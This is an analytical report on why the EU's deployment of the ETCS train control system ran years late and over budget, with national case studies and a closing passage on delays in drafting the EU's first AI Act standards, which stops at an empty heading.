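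The Commission has proposed a label for ETCS products that fully meet the common standard and work with one another. Equipment with the label would be approved faster, and EU funding might eventually depend on it. That would reward countries for giving up their variants, whereas under the present rules those that moved first have often paid the most. EIM wants every change to the specification to include a migration path for existing equipment.

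The TSIs are still not stable. Gherghinescu asked the conference whether they really needed an update every two years, yet in 2026 the European Commission made so many small changes to the 2023 TSI that it replaced the annexes in full. A larger change will follow because the mobile technology behind the railways' current radio system is becoming obsolete. Engineers expect to finish the specification for the new radio system in 2027, and it should enter the TSIs by the end of 2028.

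## Missed deadlines and rising costs, 2009–2026

For seven years after the specification became binding, the EU had no general deadline for installing it. New lines and trains had to comply, but existing equipment could stay. In July 2009 the Commission adopted the first European Deployment Plan, which set deadlines for six main corridors and the ports and freight yards they serve. Railways missed both of the plan's main targets by a wide margin and are far behind on the targets the EU has set since.

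### Targets and results

In 2013 the EU added deadlines for the trans-European transport network (TEN-T), its planned network of main routes. The most important lines form the core network, and the comprehensive network adds many secondary lines to it.

| Target | Set in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km by the end of 2015 | 2009 | About 4,100 km in late 2016 |
| 25,000 km by the end of 2020 | 2009 | 12,400 km at the end of 2024 |
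| Whole core network by the end of 2030 | 2013 | 10,600 km (17%) at the end of 2024 |
| Whole comprehensive network by the end of 2050 | 2013 | 12,400 km (10%) at the end of 2024 |

The targets and the 2016 result come from the European Court of Auditors. The 2024 figures come from a work plan by Matthias Ruete, the Commission's coordinator for ERTMS, which ERA's *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026) and Railway PRO's *Trackside ERTMS deployment* summarise. Growth between 2016 and 2024 looks faster than it was because the Commission's 2016 count covered only the nine main corridors, about 51,000 km of the core network, while the 2024 count of 12,400 km includes every equipped line on TEN-T.

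Progress in 2016 was also uneven. Of the 26 countries on the main corridors, 13 had not equipped any of their sections, and Spain had more than a quarter of the total equipped length. Of the six countries the auditors visited, only Spain and the Netherlands had met their 2015 targets.

The Commission adopted a new plan in January 2017. It gave many of the late sections new dates up to 2023 and listed the rest as "beyond 2023", with no deadline except the general one of 2030. Train operators could not plan their own purchases without knowing when each line would change over.

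### The pace that 2030 requires

The core network is 62,960 km long, according to Jackson. Railways had equipped 10,600 km by the end of 2024, which left 52,360 km to equip in six years, or about 8,700 km a year. Schmidt (2026), in *ERA ERTMS Conference Opening*, gave a rounder length of 50,000 km, which would still require about 6,600 km a year.

Between the end of 2016 and the end of 2024, the total rose from 4,121 km to 12,400 km, or about 1,035 km a year. The true pace was lower because the first count excluded lines away from the main corridors. Meeting the 2030 deadline would therefore take more than eight times the past pace.

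Governments do not plan to meet the 2030 deadline for installing ETCS on the core network. If every country keeps to its plan, about 22,000 km more will be equipped by then, bringing coverage to 51%, 28 years after the Commission adopted the first TSI. Even this requires about 3,700 km a year. At the past pace, coverage would not reach half before about 2045.

Railway PRO's *Only 19% of vehicles are equipped with onboard ETCS in the EU* reports that 8,730 of about 45,060 vehicles had ETCS at the end of 2024. Owners had signed contracts to equip another 4,226 (9%) and planned to equip 9,370 more (21%), but had no plans for the remaining 22,737, about half of the fleet. They had equipped about 850 vehicles a year since 2021. The data do not give the ETCS version for 5,116 of the equipped vehicles, so it is unclear how many can use the newest lines.

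A vehicle with no plan for ETCS may still be replaced by one that has it. The EU has required ETCS on new vehicles ordered since 2012 or put into service since 2015, except those for regional traffic. But the auditors put the average life of rail investments at around 30 years, so a train that entered service in 2014 would last on average until about 2044. Replacement alone would therefore take until the mid-2040s, and longer for regional trains.

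### Why track and train owners wait

Suppose one company owns a line and another owns all the trains that use it. Equipping the line costs €5 million, and so does equipping the trains. Once both have ETCS, each company gains €8 million, because more trains fit on the line and both can get rid of old equipment. If only one of them has it, neither gains anything. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

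| | Train owner equips | Train owner waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Track owner equips** | Each gains €3 million | Track owner loses €5 million |
| **Track owner waits** | Train owner loses €5 million | No change |

Each company should equip if it expects the other to, and otherwise wait. If the track owner puts the probability that the trains will be ready at *p*, its expected gain from equipping is (8*p* − 5) million euros, which is positive only when *p* is above 62.5%. A credible deadline can help a great deal because it raises *p* for both companies at no cost, but a missed deadline lowers *p*.

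Now suppose each company gains only €3 million, while passengers, freight customers and other railways together gain €10 million. If both companies equip, each loses €2 million, although Europe as a whole is €6 million better off. Each company now does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so persuading either company that the other will be ready no longer helps. Someone must pay each of them more than €2 million or force them to invest.

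Real railways fall between these two cases. A 2016 study for the Commission found that ERTMS would pay off on each main corridor as a whole, but mostly in the long term. The auditors pointed out that the study did not show whether the companies that paid would recover their costs. The Commission replied that some of these companies do benefit, but acknowledged that the financial case could be hard to make for others.

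As a result, the equipment does little for its owner. Poland bought trains with ETCS, but only 218 km of its 3,763 km of main corridors had it, so the trains ran with the system switched off almost everywhere. Finland has trains with ETCS but no lines that use it. Ruete's *Supporting on-board European ERTMS deployment* (2022) called the problem a "vicious cycle". Railway PRO's *ERTMS deployment in EU Member States remains very slow* reports that by 2026 his work plan described it as widely accepted that track and trains had to change together.

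EU grants were meant to narrow the gap between those who pay and those who benefit. They totaled about €4 billion for 2007–2020, which the auditors put at less than 5% of the cost of equipping the main corridors and the trains. Railways asked for several times more than was available, yet the EU withdrew half of the money it had awarded from its main transport fund for 2007–2013, including all of Denmark's. It did so mainly because testing, certification and changes to the specification often took longer than the period in which the grants could be spent.

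### Germany

Germany is an example of how a railway with good signals can delay its neighbours. In 2017 its infrastructure manager considered its two older systems satisfactory. LZB covered 2,600 km, allowed speeds of about 300 km/h, and was due to reach the end of its life around 2030. PZB covered 32,000 km of conventional track and could last longer. At the end of 2016, only 80 km of Germany's 8,193 km of main corridors had ETCS.

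The delays in Germany, which had more of the main corridors than any other country, also affected its neighbors. The Netherlands had equipped its freight line from the port of Rotterdam to the German border at Zevenaar. Germany cancelled its first EU-funded project to equip the corridor's German section, from Emmerich to Basel, and later began another on most of the same route. Austria and Belgium had also equipped lines up to the German border, but the auditors found no cross-border section in commercial operation with ETCS on the German side. Germany planned to equip 60% of its main corridor lines by 2030, which would not complete any corridor. A Dutch freight operator still needed German equipment on its locomotives, so it gained less from the Dutch investment than it would have if both countries had equipped their lines together.

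### Deadlines without penalties

The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a government that breaks EU law, and the case may end in the EU's Court of Justice. When it became clear that countries would miss the 2009 plan's deadlines, the Commission decided not to do this. Instead, in December 2014 it began negotiating with ministries and infrastructure managers, which led to the 2017 plan.

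Negotiation produced dates that governments supported, and a court judgment would not have got balises installed. But negotiation also showed railways that they could miss a deadline without legal consequences. Railways that had invested on time were left with equipment that their neighbours could not yet use. In ALLRAIL's *Evolution of ERTMS governance needed to move deployment forward*, associations of train operators and leasing companies argue that they can no longer wait for governments to coordinate on their own, and ask for strong monitoring at EU level.

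The plans of 2009 and 2017 also set no date for switching off Class B systems. Governments had to send the Commission indicative dates in 2017, but only for lines where they expected to remove the old system within 15 years. Without a firm date, train owners can always postpone ETCS, and infrastructure managers that install it have to maintain two systems. The Commission agreed that a removal plan could speed up the change significantly, but said that existing law did not allow it to force countries to remove their old systems and that larger countries would probably resist ambitious dates.

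The TEN-T Regulation now sets those dates. It also defines an "extended core" between the core and comprehensive networks.

| Network | ETCS installed by | Class B removed by |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 2030 | 2040 |
| Extended core | 2040 | 2045 |
| Comprehensive | 2050 | 2050 |

If countries meet the last of these deadlines, the old systems will disappear from TEN-T 61 years after work on ERTMS began. Current fleet plans fall short of the first deadline. They would put ETCS on about 18,600 vehicles by 2040, leaving some 26,000 of today's fleet unable to run on a core network without Class B equipment. The real gap should be smaller, because owners will scrap many of these vehicles by then and few countries have submitted plans for the years after 2030. But an infrastructure manager that removed its old signals on time could still shut out many of its customers.

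### What the whole system costs

The Commission maintains that it did not need an overall cost estimate at the start, because the law required ERTMS only on new lines and where railways were replacing their signals anyway, and in those cases it cost no more than the alternatives. That argument became weaker once the EU set deadlines for whole networks, which included lines whose signals still had years of life left.

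The Commission's first studies, published in 2015 and 2016, estimated only the cost of the equipment and its installation on the main corridors, at €100,000 to €350,000 per kilometre, or €5 billion to €18 billion in total.

The auditors reached a much higher figure by starting from the budgets of the two countries they had visited that planned to use ERTMS on a large part of their networks:

| | Budget | Length | Cost per km |
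|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | €2.52 billion | 2,132 km | €1.18 million |
| Netherlands | €4.9 billion | 2,886 km | €1.69 million |

They multiplied the average of the two, €1.44 million per kilometre, by the length of each network. This gave €73 billion for the main corridors and €177 billion for the comprehensive network. Fitting about 22,000 existing vehicles would add €11 billion. The auditors rounded the totals to "up to" €80 billion and €190 billion.

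The Commission objected that up to two thirds of such costs were not directly related to ERTMS. The budgets included new power supplies and interlockings, the equipment that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. Railways would have had to replace much of this eventually. The Commission also suggested that high wages had made the Danish and Dutch programmes expensive. The auditors accepted that some of the work might be necessary even without ERTMS.

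Removing two thirds of the auditors' cost per kilometre leaves about €480,000, still above the top of the Commission's range. On the main corridors that would come to about €24 billion. This reduced figure is a better estimate of what ERTMS itself adds. The auditors' full figure is more useful for predicting how long the change will take, because the Commission describes the associated works as a prerequisite for putting ERTMS into service. A railway that cannot afford new interlockings may have to postpone ETCS as well.

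### The price of a retrofit

The average cost of fitting ETCS to an existing vehicle rose about 19% a year, from €450,000 in 2018 to €900,000 in 2022, according to a study by the consultancies EY and Ineco for the Commission. Installation accounts for 40–50% of the cost, and design and authorisation for 20–30% each. Train operators told the auditors in 2017 that ETCS on a new locomotive cost about €300,000, or 15% of the locomotive's price.

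Retrofits cost more partly because engineers have to fit a modern computer into a vehicle not designed for one. According to Thomas Wintle's summary of the suppliers' position, printed alongside Jackson's report, suppliers often have to work with incomplete information about older vehicles and with non-standard connections, sometimes without full support from the original manufacturer.

Early buyers saved little. An owner who retrofitted a locomotive in 2018 and paid the average price for an upgrade in 2022 spent €850,000 in total. An owner who waited until 2022 paid €900,000 but kept the money for four more years. Between 2018 and 2022, the first owner could use ETCS on only a small part of the network.

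### Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden

With no original estimate for the whole EU, national programmes give a better idea of how far costs and dates slipped.

Denmark had one of the strongest reasons to change, because a 2006 study found that its signals were obsolete and could be kept in operation until 2020 at the latest. It became the first EU country to choose ERTMS for its whole state network with no national system as a fallback. In 2009 it approved a programme to finish equipping both track and trains by 2021, according to Railway Gazette International.

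By October 2016 the work was at least two years late and above its original budget, as The Copenhagen Post's *Danish state train operator behind schedule and over budget on switching signals* (2016) reported. A 2017 review found that the biggest problem was retrofitting existing trains. Denmark revised its contract with Alstom, the supplier of the on-board equipment, and moved the completion date to 2030. It later moved the date to 2033, partly because it had added projects such as the railway tunnel to Germany. The programme was planned for 12 years and is now due to take 24, and some of the old signals will have to work 13 years beyond the 2006 study's estimate of how long they could last.

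Banedanmark's *Signalprogrammet* (2025), a status report by the Danish infrastructure manager, shows that trains were no longer the main constraint on the rollout. By January 2025, 282 of the programme's 321 vehicles were approved to run on ETCS lines. The new system was in use on just over 910 km of track, less than half of the planned length. A software update in summer 2024 had caused errors that delayed trains, and Banedanmark rated Alstom's traffic management software as a serious and growing risk.

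The delays also affected other projects. Denmark's old signals need protection from the current from overhead electric lines, so the country planned to replace them before electrifying the railway through Jutland. New electric trains were due to reach Aalborg in 2026. Because of late changes to the track layout at Aarhus station, Banedanmark estimated a 40–60% chance that the section needed for those trains would be five or six months late.

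The same programme included Copenhagen's suburban S-train network, which is separate from the main lines and uses a different signalling system. Its last line changed over in September 2022, about 11 years before the rest of the country is due to finish. A self-contained network avoids many of the problems of fitting a common system to several operators' trains.

The final Danish cost is still unclear. Banedanmark's *Målbillede for økonomistyring i Signalprogrammet*, a document on managing the programme's finances, gives a total limit of 20 billion kroner, about €2.7 billion. By January 2025 Banedanmark had allocated the whole reserve and expected to spend the full appropriation. It had drawn up a new budget, which was part of confidential negotiations with suppliers, whose demands it called very large.

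The Dutch €4.9 billion is a planning-stage budget, so it does not show how much the programme overspent. The Netherlands had already equipped 359 km of its 822 km of main corridors by the end of 2016, a much larger share than most countries, but its programme covered more than three times that length of line.

In Sweden the dates changed more often. In January 2020 Trafikverket, the national infrastructure manager, postponed completion in the south by two years, to 2029, to give operators time to replace or retrofit their trains. Railway Gazette reported Trafikverket's assurance that this would not affect the total cost. Later that year Trafikverket postponed the iron ore line, which runs through the far north to the Norwegian border. RailTech's *Key risks for ERTMS deployment in Sweden* linked both decisions to on-board equipment and track modernisation.

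Preparatory work on the iron ore line began in May 2019. Trafikverket's *Development and timetable for ERTMS* gave May 2024 as the start of commissioning and expected the national programme to continue until after 2040. Eurailpress' *ERTMS auf der Erzbahn erst 2033* reports that the line is now due in 2033 and describes the latest delay as at least four years. The new date is about nine years after commissioning was supposed to begin.

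The Swedish government has nonetheless decided to install ERTMS faster elsewhere. Its new national transport plan, presented in April 2026, is meant to sharply increase the pace of installation compared with the previous plan, according to the infrastructure ministry's slides (Landsbygds- och infrastrukturdepartementet, *Presentationsbilder från pressträff 28 april 2026 om ny nationell plan för transportinfrastruktur*, 2026).

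## Countries that replaced their train control faster

Luxembourg, Belgium and Switzerland have put ETCS on all or nearly all of their main lines, while the EU as a whole has equipped about 10% of the trans-European network. Even these three needed 12 to 18 years to equip their track after deciding to do so, and only Luxembourg has stopped using its old system.

### Luxembourg

Luxembourg's national railway, CFL, decided in 1999 to install ETCS on its whole network of about 270 km. Its board chose the European system because almost every line continues into a neighbouring country, according to *Provision of Complete Luxembourg Railway Network with ETCS Level 1* (Feltz, Kast and colleagues, 2003).

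CFL used Level 1. A small electronic unit at each signal measures the current in the lamps to determine what the signal is showing, then loads the matching message into the balise there (Arend, Pott and colleagues, 2018). CFL could therefore add ETCS without replacing its signals or signal boxes.

Luxembourg planned to have ETCS working by 2009, and in 2005 it set 30 June 2017 as the date for ending the old system, Memor II+. According to *National rail network modernization with ETCS*, by the supplier Thales, ETCS covered 90% of the network in 2011. Equipping CFL's own fleet of more than 100 trains cost over €30 million, or roughly €300,000 each, according to Alstom.

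Four months before that date, a CFL regional train heading for Thionville in France passed a stop signal at 131 km/h and hit a freight train, killing the regional train's driver. Both the train and the track had ETCS, but France had not yet authorised CFL's trains to use it on French lines, so the train was running towards the border on the older system, Memor II+. The Memor II+ trackside equipment had failed to send a warning at the previous signal. *Collision ferroviaire du 14 février 2017 à Dudelange* (Administration des enquêtes techniques, 2020) lists the late switch to ETCS among the underlying weaknesses and attributes the repeated postponements partly to late decisions at European level.

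The investigators recommended running on ETCS alone as soon as possible, but some operators could not equip their trains in time, so the rail authority let the June 2017 date pass. It ended Memor II+ on 1 January 2020, except on a freight route where trains could use the system for another year, according to the transport ministry's *Rapport d'activité 2019* (Ministère de la Mobilité et des Travaux publics, 2020).

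The collision led the authority to shorten one exemption. The French railway SNCF had been allowed to run without ETCS until mid-2021, and the authority moved that deadline to the end of 2019. Delano, a Luxembourg news site, reported that only 12 of the 25 French trains on the route from Nancy and Metz would be ready. SNCF's regional trains would therefore turn back at Thionville until the whole fleet complied, and passengers would have to change there. The line carried about 12,000 commuters a day. The transport minister pointed out that the operators had had 12 years' notice.

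### Belgium

On 15 February 2010 two trains collided at Buizingen, near Brussels, killing 19 people. The accident strengthened the case for automatic protection, and in 2011 the Belgian railways adopted a master plan to install ETCS on the whole network. Infrabel, the infrastructure manager, finished in December 2025. The Brussels Times' *Railway tracks fully equipped with safety system to monitor train speed* puts the cost at about €2.8 billion for 6,399 km of main track, with more than 48,000 balises. That is about €440,000 per kilometre, which looks low beside other countries' costs per kilometre of line because Belgium counts each track of a double line separately.

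Railway Gazette International reports that Infrabel installed Level 2 on 2,361 km, Level 1 with full supervision on 2,783 km, and Level 1 with Limited Supervision on 1,113 km. Limited Supervision is a simpler mode in which the driver still follows the signals beside the track. The head of Siemens Mobility, which supplied the Level 2 equipment, said that part was completed on time, ten years after it started. But RailUK had reported that the original €510 million contract ran from 2014 to 2022.

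Equipping the trains also ran late. A royal decree of May 2025 gave their owners two more years to install ETCS, according to *Infrabel completes deployment of ETCS on the entire Belgian rail network* (Bustos, 2025). The two older systems will therefore stay in use until December 2027, which is still 13 years before the EU requires countries to remove old systems from the core network.

### Switzerland

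The Swiss Federal Office of Transport decided in 2000 to replace the country's two national train control systems, SIGNUM and ZUB. *Fact-Sheet European Train Control System (ETCS)* (2008), from SBB, the largest Swiss railway, explains that both systems were close to the end of their lives, a new timetable needed faster trains running closer together, and the government wanted the freight route between Rotterdam and Genoa to work across borders.

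The Swiss started with the trains, fitting more than 3,000 vehicles with an ETCS antenna and a module for reading balises between 2000 and 2003, according to Luetscher (2022), from the transport office. The module reads a part of the balise's message that carries national data and passes it to the train's old equipment, without running ETCS. Engineers could then replace the old trackside transmitters with balises that sent both kinds of data, so that older trains read the national part and newer trains the European part. Track owners could do this before every train had a full ETCS computer, and existing trains lost no functions when the track changed.

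This approach also needed a change to the European specification. ETCS then required full speed supervision at every signal, but the Swiss had supervised braking only at the most dangerous ones and used a simpler warning and automatic stop elsewhere. SBB and several other railways asked the European authorities for a mode that allowed this combination. The resulting mode, Limited Supervision, became part of Baseline 3.

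In 2012 the Swiss transport office ordered 14 infrastructure managers to convert about 3,850 km by the end of 2017, according to the ERTMS Users Group. SBB, which ran about 3,000 km of this, had budgeted just over 300 million francs to replace some 11,000 devices (UIC's *Switzerland*, 2011). That was about 100,000 francs per kilometre. Crews could convert up to 15 signals a day.

By the end of 2018, only 16 Swiss sections were unfinished. *ETCS / GSM-R Standortbestimmung* (Bundesamt für Verkehr, 2019) shows that seven of them belonged to the French, Italian or German infrastructure managers. On one line near the French border, the Swiss kept the old transmitters until 2021 for French trains that worked only with them. Luxembourg had refused to keep its old transmitters for such trains.

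The old trackside equipment is gone from nearly all the network, but the old system still works through the balises. Of about 3,400 vehicles, 1,600 had only the old equipment (Schumacher and Favre, 2024, *An update on the Swiss ERTMS Strategy*). In 2019 the office expected the balises to keep sending the national data until about 2035.

The cheap conversion to Limited Supervision will not last either, because no EU country actively supports the system's further development, according to the Federal Office of Transport's *Swiss ERTMS Strategy* (2023). Switzerland now has to convert its network a second time, to Level 2, which covered only 260 km in 2024. Swiss train operators are as reluctant to pay for this as those elsewhere in Europe. Schumacher and Favre report that some infrastructure managers are waiting for a revolutionary, cheaper signalling system that is always "coming soon".

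### The United States

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Federal accident investigators had been asking for automatic train control for decades, and within five weeks of the collision Congress passed a law requiring it.

The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control on main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic cargoes. The law required the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running over switches left in the wrong position. The railroads could choose their own technology, as long as one company's trains could run under the system on another company's track.

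Few railroads would have done this voluntarily. The Federal Railroad Administration, the regulator, estimated that the costs would be about 20 times the safety benefits. The large freight railroads spent more than $10 billion, mostly their own money.

By autumn 2015 most railroads were far from ready, and several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic cargo rather than break the law. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress, and most needed the extra time. On 29 December 2020 the regulator announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles (about 92,600 km) that the law covered. That was 12 years after the law passed and five years after the original deadline.

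The Americans had an easier task than the Europeans in one respect, because most of their lines had no automatic train control to remove, and positive train control works on top of the existing signals and operating rules. But dozens of separate companies had to make their equipment work together.

### New lines and China

A railway that builds a new line can order the track equipment and the trains together, and trains that stay on that line need no second system. Saudi Arabia's high-speed line between Mecca and Medina, about 450 km long, opened in 2018 with ETCS Level 2, one operator and one fleet.

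New lines in Europe rarely have these advantages. SBB's 45 km line between Bern and Zurich was new, but its trains continued onto the old network. SBB had to retrofit about 500 vehicles and train 2,300 drivers. After five years of development and testing, it began commercial service with ETCS in July 2006 and switched to round-the-clock operation the following March.

China was building a new network, and one body, the Ministry of Railways, made the decisions. It owned the track, ran the trains and, in the early 2000s, wrote the Chinese Train Control System (CTCS), a standard with levels modelled on those of ETCS. Level 2, which uses balises and electrical circuits in the track, entered service in April 2007. Level 3, the counterpart of ETCS Level 2, followed on the line between Wuhan and Guangzhou in December 2009.

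China has since built nearly all of its high-speed network, which reached about 48,000 km by the end of 2024. It kept earlier domestic equipment on most of its older lines. Its record is therefore good evidence of how quickly a country can build with a common system, but it offers little evidence of how quickly a country can replace an old one.

### What the faster programmes had in common

| | Decision | Track finished | Years | Old system |
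|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 1999 | 2011 (90%) | 12 | Ended in 2020, with one exception |
| Belgium | 2011 | 2025 | 14 | Due to end in 2027 |
| Switzerland | 2000 | 2018 (nearly all) | 18 | Still in use through the new balises |
| United States | 2008 | 2020 | 12 | Existing signals remain |

Countries that committed to replacing train control across their full network have timelines of 12 to 24 years from their own decision, with Denmark at 24. Counting from the start of European work in 1989, Luxembourg took 31 years to retire its old system.

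Luxembourg and Switzerland chose ETCS for reasons other than accidents, the most visible explanation for faster replacement. Where accidents did matter, they sped up decisions much more than installation. Congress took five weeks to pass its law, and the railroads took 12 years to comply. Belgium finished equipping its track almost 16 years after the Buizingen accident.

An accident can also slow a programme down if the new system is at fault. In July 2011 a Chinese high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou after lightning damaged the train control equipment, and 40 people died. The official investigation found serious design flaws in the equipment. After the crash, China cut train speeds and temporarily stopped approving new lines.

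A single decision-maker helped China and Switzerland. In Switzerland, one organisation sets the same ETCS specifications and operating rules for every railway. But the American railroads finished in 12 years without one, and Denmark is late despite having a single manager for its state network. Even in Luxembourg, the government's control ended at the border, and trains from France were among the last obstacles.

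An ageing system gives a railway a reason to start replacing it, since the railway has to buy something new anyway. SIGNUM and ZUB fit this explanation. Belgium's TBL1+ does not, because it dated only from the 2000s, and Denmark's programme ran late even though its signals were obsolete.

Fixed dates had a clearer effect, although nearly all of them slipped. Luxembourg postponed switching off its old system by two and a half years and Belgium by two, while Congress extended its deadline by five. These dates still worked better than the EU's 2009 plan, probably because missing them had consequences. French trains lost access to Luxembourg, and American railroads faced fines or a shutdown. Switzerland is the exception, since it converted its track without setting a date for ending the old system, but nearly half its vehicles still have no ETCS.

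Public funding does not distinguish fast programmes from slow ones either. Public funds cover about half the cost of Swiss rail transport, but Schumacher and Favre say there was no special fund for ERTMS. American freight railroads paid for most of their own equipment, while Denmark funded its programme publicly and is still late. The engineering consultancy Ramboll, in *Solving Europe's rail signalling challenge* (2026), credits the leading countries' progress to legislation, lasting political agreement and stable funding, and presents Denmark as a model alongside Belgium. Denmark had all three, so they cannot be enough on their own.

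How much old equipment a country tried to replace at once fits the record better. Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States added automatic protection to existing signals, and Belgium did the same on more than half of its track. On one 160 km line in southern Belgium, Infrabel added ETCS for €24.7 million, about €154,000 per kilometre, and the EU paid half. Denmark instead chose to replace its signals, interlockings and train equipment in one programme.

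Five countries are too few to prove that this made the difference, and Belgium also installed Level 2 on a large part of its network. Adding to the old signals also postpones some of the work. The Swiss finished in 18 years at a low cost, but they now have to replace the version of ETCS they installed.

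## The European Union's first AI standards, 2021–2026

Luxembourg, Belgium and Switzerland installed a train control specification that engineers across Europe had spent a decade writing. The EU's rules on AI have not reached that stage. The AI Act became law in 2024, but by mid-October 2026 only one of the standards that the Commission had ordered to support it had legal effect. That standard took almost 41 months from order to legal effect, compared with the 23 months the Commission had allowed for the whole set.

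### The order and the committee

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Two months later CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission sent them its formal request for standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

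In May 2023 the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act. Their changes included a chapter on general-purpose models, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes. JTC 21 therefore started work on standards for legal requirements that could still change. The Commission announced in its 2024 work programme that it would revise the request to match the final Act. But it issued the new version, M/613, only in June 2025, after the first request's deadline of 30 April 2025 had passed.

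| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| 22 May 2023 | Commission requests standards (M/593) |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 30 April 2025 | Original deadline for the standards |
| June 2025 | Revised request (M/613) |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote on the first standard, EN 18286, closes |
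| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286 |

The citation came 40 months and 22 days after the first request. The original deadline applied only to the standards bodies, so adoption is a fairer measure of the delay than citation. The first standard, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months late. The Commission then took another three months to assess it and publish the citation.

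Drafting took most of the time. The public consultation on EN 18286, which the standards bodies call the Enquiry, opened on 30 October 2025, 29 months after the request. Drafting alone therefore took six months longer than the Commission had allowed for the whole process.

### Why the drafts ran late

In February 2025, about ten weeks before the deadline, roughly a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its research service read every draft. They used a general checklist for reviewing standards that the Commission and the standards bodies had agreed on. Under that checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible so that anyone can verify the results. A clause that told a company to test accuracy "appropriately" would fail, because two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

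In February 2026, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that the officials had found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and structure, and how they fitted together. The last problem resembles the one Frøsig's team faced with ETCS in the 1990s. A company's risk assessment determines what it needs to test, and its quality system has to record the results, so the drafters of each AI standard depended on what the others decided.

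JTC 21 also had little existing work to build on. The committee had to turn legal aims, including the protection of fundamental rights, into requirements engineers can check. Even for quality management, the subject with the longest history in other industries, the Commission ruled out the international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, because its purpose and its idea of risk differ from the law's.

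The committee was also large. Its plenary in Stavanger, Norway, in May 2025 drew more than 160 participants, in person and online, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025). Members included companies, universities, campaign groups and trade unions, and European standards depend on consensus. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but have no vote and do not write the text.

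A large committee can still have few people who draft. The EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. An EU evaluation in June 2025 found that such organisations struggled with the length and cost of the process and with a lack of skills. The environmental group ECOS mostly monitors the AI work. To finish the late drafts, CEN and CENELEC chose experts who were already active in the committee, which suggests they had no others to call on.

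None of these sources measures how much each cause contributed. The late revision of the request probably mattered less than it seems, because JTC 21 had been working on the same broad subjects since 2023. The shortage of existing standards looks more important, because even a smaller or better-staffed committee would have had to work out what counts as an acceptable test for bias.

### Speed against consensus

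A European standard normally goes through two rounds of approval. National standards bodies first comment on the draft in the Enquiry, and their comments can lead to changes. They then cast a Formal Vote on the final text.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the AI standards in October 2025, after the Commission had urged them to deal with the delays. Under the package described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". If the Enquiry on a draft was positive, the boards would skip the Formal Vote. They wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

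CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary and pointed out that the Enquiry stayed open to all national members and stakeholders. But when they skip the vote, they deal with comments from the Enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If one country's standards body thinks a test in a draft is too weak but most others approve the draft, the standard is published with the weak test. Under the normal procedure, that body could ask for a stronger test before publication and vote against the final text if the drafters refused.

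Consumer groups and small firms stand to lose most from this. They have fewer experts than large companies, so they are less likely to have someone in the drafting group and more likely to rely on the later stages. But taking longer to improve the text also left companies without a standard for longer, and in October 2025 the first high-risk rules were still due to apply in August 2026.

Europe published its train control standards first and corrected them later, so Spain had to upgrade more than half of its early ETCS lines. A revised AI standard should cost less to adopt, because a company can rewrite a procedure more easily than a railway can replace track equipment, but the company would still have to redo its documentation and perhaps its tests.

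iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for EN 18286, records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so the standard did not use the main shortcut. Approval was still fairly quick, taking a little over eight months from the opening of the Enquiry to adoption.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The shortened procedure made it more important to know who sat on the committee, and outsiders could not easily find out. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, had complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and meeting minutes.

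The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It based this on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had sent to members in March 2025. The Commission had no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so neither claim about who dominates the committee can be checked from public records. Even a head count would not show who dominates, because members who only attend meetings have less influence than those who write the text.

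The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them. The Commission said that publishing the committee's papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, private organisations that sell their standards.

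Part of the dispute was about when a standard becomes part of EU law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission holds that a standard joins EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the ruling therefore does not cover drafts. On that reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since 14 October 2026. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public could also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

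Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, and EN 18286 was already in use by then.

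### What EN 18286 covers

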